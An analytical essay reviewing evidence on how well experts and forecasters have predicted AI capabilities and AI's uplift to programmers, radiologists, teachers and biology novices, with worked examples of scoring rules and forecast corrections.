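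The ranking of the groups is also uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. On the core task that most people managed, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models. There is therefore strong evidence that forecasters overrated what beginners with AI would achieve, but much weaker evidence that they overrated the difference AI would make.

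Using the models seems to have lowered people's opinion of them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to have a success rate of 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. They may have overcorrected. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) read the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better. Treating the trial as proof that beginners lack the hands-on skill to use good advice would repeat the mistake of the doctor who relies on a trial of an old model.

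The METR essay adds that a trial like this can understate what AI could do for people outside the trial, because participants may be slow to learn to use a model and other developers may take months to build useful tools on top of it.

### Programmers who expected to save time

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the large public software projects they helped to maintain. The programmers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. They completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

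The table converts everyone's estimates into the time that a job would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| The programmers, before the jobs | 76 |
| The programmers, after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The AI experts' forecasts were less accurate than the programmers', although the experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. After many hours of using the tools, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

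They misjudged the effect of AI, but they were not bad at estimating time in general. Their predictions for individual jobs correlated about 0.6 with how long the jobs took.

Their behaviour, like their answers, suggests that they overrated AI. Even when the coin toss allowed AI, they didn't have to use it, so a programmer who knew it would slow her down could have avoided the delay. Some may have accepted slower work because it took less effort, which a few mentioned. Others said the experiment had led them to use AI more than usual, but AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the rest.

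Becker and colleagues found some evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects were large and full of unwritten conventions. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a job by itself but left out documentation or tests. A programmer may remember the working code that appeared within minutes better than the hour of finishing work that followed.

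The slowdown is less certain than the programmers' overestimate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, also estimates a slowdown of 19%, but its margin of error runs from a 0.2% time saving to a 42% slowdown. The study had only 16 programmers, too few to rule out that AI made no difference. But even a 0.2% saving would be a hundredth of what the programmers thought they had saved.

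### What METR has found with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers from the original study now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error was wide, from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited programmers were 4% faster, which could easily be due to chance.

The true gain is probably larger, because people who expected a great deal from AI avoided the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs for the same reason. One said they avoided jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

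An 18% saving is close to the 20% that the original programmers reported for early 2025. Their estimate was badly wrong for the tools they had used, but it may have been about right, or even too low, for the tools that came out a few months later. Someone who learned only that programmers overrate AI, and subtracted 40 percentage points from every later claim, could end up underrating it.

People's own reports of how much AI helps them have meanwhile become much more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower figures for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build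 a dashboard in an hour instead of three days, but the dashboard may not matter much.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group, though they may have been overcorrecting. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

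Estimates of uplift go out of date as quickly as estimates of ability. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helped. But a programmer who measured her own gain with Opus 4.6 should not assume she would get the same gain from a newer model.

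The best recent evidence of large gains comes from an AI company. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to help from AI. However, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

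### Accepting a machine's mistakes

Professionals can also trust AI too much in individual cases. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

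| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

Such results do not necessarily mean that the radiologists overrated AI in general. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time on her own and cannot tell when a program is wrong. Always copying a program that is right 70% of the time, as in the main part of this experiment, lowers her accuracy by 10 points. Always copying one that is right 95% of the time raises it by 15 points, even though she accepts all of its mistakes. Copying the program is a mistake only if it is less accurate than she is, or if she could have caught its mistakes with reasonable effort.

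A wrong suggestion from a colleague could also mislead people, so isolating the effect of AI requires changing only who the suggestion is said to come from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark, telling some that another teacher had given it and others that an AI system had. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. They corrected overly generous marks about equally often whether the mark was attributed to a teacher or to AI. When the mark was too harsh, they were less likely to correct it if they thought it came from AI, which widened the gap between the revised mark and a fair one by 22%.

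General trust in AI cannot explain this, because teachers would then have accepted the generous marks too. Megalokonomou thinks people see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers also say they distrust AI. A survey of their opinions might therefore have found that they underrate AI, even though they let its harsh mistakes stand in practice. The radiologists' behaviour also differed from their opinions, since they gave AI advice lower ratings but followed it just as often.

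Experts who know that AI makes mistakes can still miss them. Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University professor who develops AI for healthcare, routinely used an AI tool to polish his papers. The tool silently added a made-up reference to one of them, and the journal noticed it before he did.

One habit can produce both automation bias and radiologists' tendency to give an X-ray program's predictions too little weight, although the two can seem contradictory. Suppose a doctor always moves their own estimate 30% of the way towards a program's, and two patients each have a true risk of 20%.

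- For one patient, she starts at 20% and the program wrongly gives 60%. She ends at 32%, so the program has pulled her 12 points away from the truth.
- For the other, she starts at 60% and the program correctly gives 20%. She ends at 48%, so she is still 28 points too high.

An experiment would show the same expert trusting a program too much if all of its suggestions were wrong, and too little if all were correct. To avoid both errors, the expert has to know when the program is likely to be right. People may also check a program's suggestions less carefully when its stated confidence is high. In Agarwal and colleagues' online experiment on judging statements, participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

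### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 of them, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

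He was partly right about accuracy, since the 2019 chest X-ray program that Agarwal and colleagues tested was more accurate than most of the radiologists in their study. But it covered only one kind of image, and the tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied in 2019 disappointed the radiology managers who tried them.

Hinton's advice on training also failed because the need for radiologists depends on more than how well software reads a scan. Radiologists also talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, and the number of scans can grow. If AI saved a quarter of the work on each scan, a one-third increase in scans would return the total work to its original level. A radiologist would probably have known more than Hinton about the rest of the job. This one case, chosen because it became famous, cannot show that AI experts usually overrate AI in other people's fields. But the machine learning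 experts in METR's first trial made a similar mistake, and they were further off than the programmers whose work they were predicting.

### Underrated alone, overrated as help?

Experts may underrate how well an AI system scores by itself but overrate how much it helps people in practice, which could reconcile these results with the evidence of underrating.

Both errors can occur in a single judgement. Suppose a beginner succeeds only if she asks a model the right question, gets a correct answer and carries it out properly. She asks well 60% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and she carries out good advice 30% of the time. Her success rate is

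0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 16%.

An expert thinks that the model is right only 60% of the time, but that she asks well 90% of the time and carries out the advice 70% of the time. He predicts

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 38%.

He has underrated the model by 30 points and still overrates the result by 22, because he expects too much of the person.

Virology fits the hypothesis best. In a 2025 survey, experts expected AI to take years to match top virologists on a written test, although a model had already done so. Forecasters in another survey then overestimated how well beginners would do with such models. But because the surveys were separate, they don't show that the same people made both errors, and the virologists' own forecast of the uplift may have been quite good. The other cases bear on only half of the hypothesis or contradict part of it.

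| Who judged | The system by itself | Its help to people |
|---|---|---|
| METR's programmers | Nobody asked | Overrated in early 2025 |
| Terence Tao on FrontierMath | Underrated future models | Nobody asked |
| Radiologists with the X-ray program | Few thought it inaccurate | Few thought it unlikely to help, but average accuracy did not improve |
| Geoffrey Hinton on radiology | Expected too much too soon | Overrated |

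Hinton does not fit because he overrated AI on both counts. The radiologists fit the second half but not the first. Joel David Hamkins may be an exception to the second half, since he rated the help he got from AI at about zero while colleagues he respects found it useful. Participants in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, who were not experts, overestimated how often a formula working alone would come close to the right answer.

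The benefit also depends on whether the work is done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered biology questions and wrote code, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is a large uplift for people who were no more expert than Active Site's participants. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports a similar contrast among professional scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. An expert who expected a large uplift could therefore be right about planning an experiment but wrong about carrying it out. However, METR's programmers did all their work on a screen and still overrated the help they got, so physical work cannot fully explain why experts overrate AI.

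Timing may explain some of the pattern better than the difference between a system's score and its usefulness does. Tao underrated models that did not yet exist, while the programmers overrated tools they were already using. Someone can overestimate today's AI and still underestimate next year's, and METR's second experiment suggests that the programmers' estimate would have been roughly accurate only a few months later. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same experts to predict both a system's own score and its uplift, for the same version and tasks.

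## How well experts have forecast AI progress

Terence Tao said that FrontierMath would probably resist AI for several years, but he gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast. Many other people have given numbers or dates, though most were AI experts or superforecasters rather than domain experts. Which group did better depends on the subject and the year.

### Steinhardt's contests

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on two benchmarks by June 2022. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes the results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, the best model at the time scored 44%. The superforecasters predicted 57%, and the result was 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high school students, the best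 model at the time scored about 7%. The superforecasters predicted about 13% and thought more than 20% was extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. In log odds, they predicted about half of the rise on MMLU and a quarter of the rise on MATH.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters did, although he thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. His forecasts a year later were much better. The July 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his predictions for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. He had probably learned from the first contest, though two results are too few to rule out luck.

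### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with events up to 2023 and judged the survey "just right". Six milestones came earlier than the median date and six later. The researchers expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander says it first did so that year.

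Although the forecasts were balanced overall, AI progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming, according to Planned Obsolescence. Alexander's verdict is also out of date. The same researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 means their forecast was about 40 years too late.

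Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time Alexander found that nine milestones had come early and none late. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. For example, the researchers expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had already done so in 2019. That was a mistake about what AI could already do rather than a forecasting error. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey, reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

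The count of nine early milestones and none late overstates the researchers' error. Their earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. One product also reached five of the milestones, so those five are closer to one surprise than to five. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Good forecasters should have had about three such surprises at most among the 32 milestones.

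Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable rather than a date. He cites Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts transformative AI about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median shift in researchers' answers was three years. It should have been zero if they had a fixed date in mind for each milestone, and six years if they had a fixed delay in mind.

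AI researchers' forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues treat this 69-year gap as an effect of framing. Because the two questions are nearly the same, the gap makes it hard to judge how far off the researchers' forecasts are.

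AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. That date was 30 years after the survey, as in Platt's law, and about 28 years too late.

A late median does not mean that the researchers thought an early solution impossible. If the chance of a solution is the same every year and reaches 50% after 30 years, the chance within the first two years is

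1 − 0.5^(2/30) = 4.5%.

So someone who held the median view in this form would have given the proof roughly a one-in-22 chance. Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the proof, so a strict reader of the question might deny that AI solved the problem by itself, but that objection can hardly explain most of a 28-year gap.

### The tournament and the logarithmic score

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of these questions were about AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test) and when AI would win a gold medal at the International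 Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament's "domain experts" were people forecasting in their own field, so on these four questions they were AI experts.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the probability p that it gave to what happened:

score = −ln(p)

A lower score is better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and one who gave the outcome no chance at all scores infinity. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is

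−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The derivative of the expected score is zero when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which happens only when p = q. Exaggerating or hedging therefore worsens the expected score.

The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the scores follow from them.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' score |
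|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.54 | 2.38 |
| Result on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Result on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 2.45 | 3.77 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.55 | 2.60 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On the Olympiad question, the experts' probability was only 6.3 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', but it was almost four times as large, and the logarithmic score captures that ratio.

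Forecasters score well by giving low probabilities to events that rarely happen. If AI had not won Olympiad gold by the question's deadline, the experts would have scored 0.09 and the superforecasters 0.02. The superforecasters lost 1.32 to the experts on this question, but they could have recovered that by being equally cautious about 20 other events that did not happen. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, probably in part because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

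Enthusiasm for their own subject may also partly explain why the experts forecast AI progress more accurately. In climate technology, both experts and superforecasters expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 320,000, but the actual amount was 10,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only about AI, so the AI results alone don't prove that they understood the future better.

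The climate results also count against the idea that forecasters are simply too conservative about every new technology.

### Biologists and a virology test

The biosecurity survey is the clearest test of domain experts in this record, because the experts were forecasting how well AI would do in their own subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments, most participants said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

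The biologists made the same mistake as the superforecasters, despite knowing the subject. Like the mathematicians who judged FrontierMath, they may have relied on how hard the questions were for people. They may also have been thinking of older models, but the survey did not record which models they had used.

The mistake mattered because the experts' risk estimates depended on how well AI did on the test. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI had done so by April 2025, so a government that relied on the experts' later date and planned for 0.3% would have planned for a fifth of the risk they attached to AI that capable. It is unclear whether 1.5% was a reasonable estimate, since beginners in Active Site's later trial got little measurable help from AI.

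### The monthly panel and Todd's scoring

The monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Just after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% forecast for 2030. However, one of the Institute's readers pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the gain was two newly solved problems.

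In April and May 2026, panellists forecast METR's time horizon, measured here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

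The experts' figure implies surprisingly slow progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 255 days takes 1.18 doublings, or one every 216 days. That is slower than any of METR's three estimates of the trend, including the one that goes back to 2019. If the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% one, the trends give these figures for the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
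|---|---|
| 216 days (implied by the median expert) | 3.4 hours |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

Todd, who is a member of the panel, had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track.

Todd's article on the previous 18 months lists many more forecasts that underestimated AI progress. He had expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but by his count AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, and the result was 5.7%. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. But Todd estimates that events overall have moved only 70%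 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

His ranking, with superforecasters further off than AI experts, agrees with the tournament, but newer results suggest that superforecasters may no longer be the most sceptical group. In late 2025, experts on the panel still tended to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups differed. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, and their median date for general AI was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts had.

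### Forecasts that were about right

The best evidence that forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress is a survey that the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran over the winter of 2024–25. Some of the median predictions for 2025 were too low, but Epoch AI found that the median was almost exact on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems (1.1 predicted, 1.13 actual), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks (88% predicted, 80.9% actual).

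These forecasters were unusual in that most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their accuracy suggests that people who follow AI closely can predict benchmark scores a year ahead. But those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so extreme optimism did not improve the forecasts.

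The timing of the survey also helped the forecasters. It was open from 30 November to 20 January, according to the AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Their median was therefore at least 16 points below the final score of 40.7%. The overall median of 40% was so close to the final score largely because other respondents had seen o3's result.

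The same people did worse on some questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They guessed too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. They also overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's biggest problem when about 0.6% did.

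Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by the autumn of 2026. This was a fairly easy forecast, because it only predicted that things would stay as they were. Still, someone who had concluded that forecasts about AI are always too low, and had raised every forecast to compensate, would have wrongly expected an economic upheaval.

### Counting independent surprises

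Errors on different benchmarks are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on them rise together, perhaps because they measure the same underlying ability.

A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent errors that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors. If ten benchmark errors have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth 10/8.2, or 1.2 independent errors. A thousand such errors would be worth only 1.25.

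The strength of the tournament's evidence depends on whether its four AI questions were independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would make the results 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four were versions of the same question, the ratio would be about 2.8, which is weak evidence.

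The same event can also surprise several groups. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at 5%. The December 2024 survey implies a similar figure. The same breakthrough surprised all of them, so their misses do not count as three separate failures.

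However, the underestimates recur over time. Forecasters guessed too low on MATH in 2022, on ChatGPT's abilities later that year, on the Olympiad and the virology test in 2025, and on FrontierMath in 2026. These errors are not fully independent either, but forecasters had time to adjust between them, so a single unexpected jump could not explain them all.

The choice of questions can itself create bias. Scores on a new benchmark often start near zero, so they have far more room to surprise people by rising than by falling. Famous predictions are biased the other way, because the boldest ones attract the most attention. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", including Hinton's about radiologists. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. Someone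 who read only this ledger would conclude that people expect too much of AI.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline also reveals underestimates of progress sooner than overestimates. Suppose someone makes 50 well-calibrated forecasts, each giving a milestone a 10% chance of happening within one year and a 50% chance within six years. After a year, about five of the milestones will have happened. A reviewer who counts only those will find five that came early and none that came late, even though the forecasts were well calibrated. Todd's article has this problem to some extent, because many of the forecasts he scored in October were for the end of December. AI could already have exceeded a forecast that was too low, but a forecast that was too high couldn't be proved wrong until the deadline. He does mention that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high.

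### Using and correcting forecasts

A group's median forecast is a better guide than one person's opinion. In the tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. Medians work because individual errors partly cancel out, but shared errors remain. For example, suppose forecasters' guesses are 15 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One person's typical error is then √(15² + 20²), or 25 points, and the median of a very large group is still 15 points too low.

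A median also hides disagreement. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. But Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. The event has since happened, so a forecast of 81% scores 0.21 on the logarithmic rule and a forecast of 30% scores 1.20, where lower is better. A policy that made sense only at a 60% chance would have fit few of the experts' own forecasts.

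#### Trends as a baseline

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and the median forecasts did not clearly beat it either. An expert who predicts slower progress than the trend should therefore give a reason for the slowdown. The LEAP members' median forecast of METR's time horizon was one such prediction, because it implied slower progress than any trend METR had estimated.

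Forecasters who extrapolate still have to choose which trend to extend. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a result halfway between the fast and slow trends. Progress stayed on the fast trend, which he could not have known from the trend line alone.

Extrapolating trends is less useful outside technical questions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that some forecasters built excellent records on AI's capabilities simply by expecting straight lines on logarithmic graphs to continue. The technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021, mostly held up, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not.

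#### Shifting a forecast in log odds

If a group's forecasts have usually been too low, one possible correction is to raise its next forecast by its average past error, measured in log odds. In Steinhardt's first contest, the result exceeded the forecast by 0.47 in log odds on MMLU and 1.90 on MATH, an average of 1.19. Adding 1.19 to the log odds of a 50% forecast would raise it to 77%.

The AI Digest survey provides a test of this correction on later forecasts, although by different people.

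| Benchmark | Median forecast | With 1.19 added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 69% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 83% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 84% | 82% |

The correction nearly eliminates the error on Cybench and slightly reduces it on OSWorld, but it makes a good or fair forecast much worse on the other two benchmarks. The average error rises from 10 to 14 percentage points.

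The correction fails partly because it is based on a contest year in which MATH scores jumped. It works only if the next year brings a similar surprise, and it will overshoot when progress slows or a score approaches its ceiling. The AI Digest's respondents had also had time to learn from earlier misses. If forecasters have already corrected for their errors, a reader who adjusts for the same errors again will overcorrect. Steinhardt improved within a year, and Todd says he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025.

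Any correction to a group's forecasts should therefore be based on that group's recent errors on similar questions, and it should be smaller when there are few errors to base it on. Company leaders' forecasts may need correcting in the opposite direction. Todd found that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

#### Dates and exact wording

Every forecast should be reported with its date and preferably the name of the best model the forecaster knew about. In the AI Digest survey, people who answered before the o3 announcement had very different evidence from those who answered after it, though only a few weeks separated them. A median forecast from early December 2024 would have been a poor guide to FrontierMath scores by Christmas.

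Wording matters as much, because similar questions can have different answers. For LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, five expert mathematicians decide whether AI "substantially assisted" in a solution. One superforecaster called that phrase highly subjective in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI operating independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Alpöge working with Claude. That collaboration fits the first question much better than the second. Forecasters on the second could turn out to be right about the date even though they did not foresee the breakthrough.

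LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the survey, at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures are different because an expert could be 90% sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree.

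### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves, at much lower cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the systems' July 2026 results on the institute's own benchmark. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that in the most recent direct contest, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the latest contest, four of them still beat every individual bot.

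Adding more bots did not help. The median forecast of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the benchmark's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases and do not resemble the new situations clients ask about. It also points out that an older model's forecasts correlated 0.994 with market prices, which suggests that the model copied them. The Metaculus contest makes it harder to dismiss the bots altogether, but neither the contest nor the benchmark establishes that they forecast unusual questions as well as people do.

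AI progress is an unusual subject to forecast. Alexander says that the best forecasting bots have underestimated it every year, as have the best human forecasters, although some experts he spoke to disagree that there is a problem. About a year ago, AI systems were also significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of some event. A bot that matches superforecasters overall may therefore share the weakness that put them behind AI experts on the tournament's four AI questions.

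Because the bots are cheap to run, researchers can question them more often than they can question experts. Questioning a panel of experts takes weeks, and LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon were nearly out of date before the survey closed. An AI forecaster can answer the same question again on the day a new model comes out. It can also answer ten differently worded versions, which would reveal an inconsistency like the 69-year gap between forecasts for "every task" and "all occupations" before anyone relied on either figure.

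## How to design expert panels that assess AI systems

Large AI companies ask experts how capable a new model is before deciding which safeguards it needs. Their safety frameworks list dangerous abilities and a threshold for each. If a company thinks its model has crossed a threshold, it has to protect against that ability. It publishes its test results in a system card. Many of the tests are automated, but in others specialists try to get dangerous help from the model (red teaming) or grade its work.

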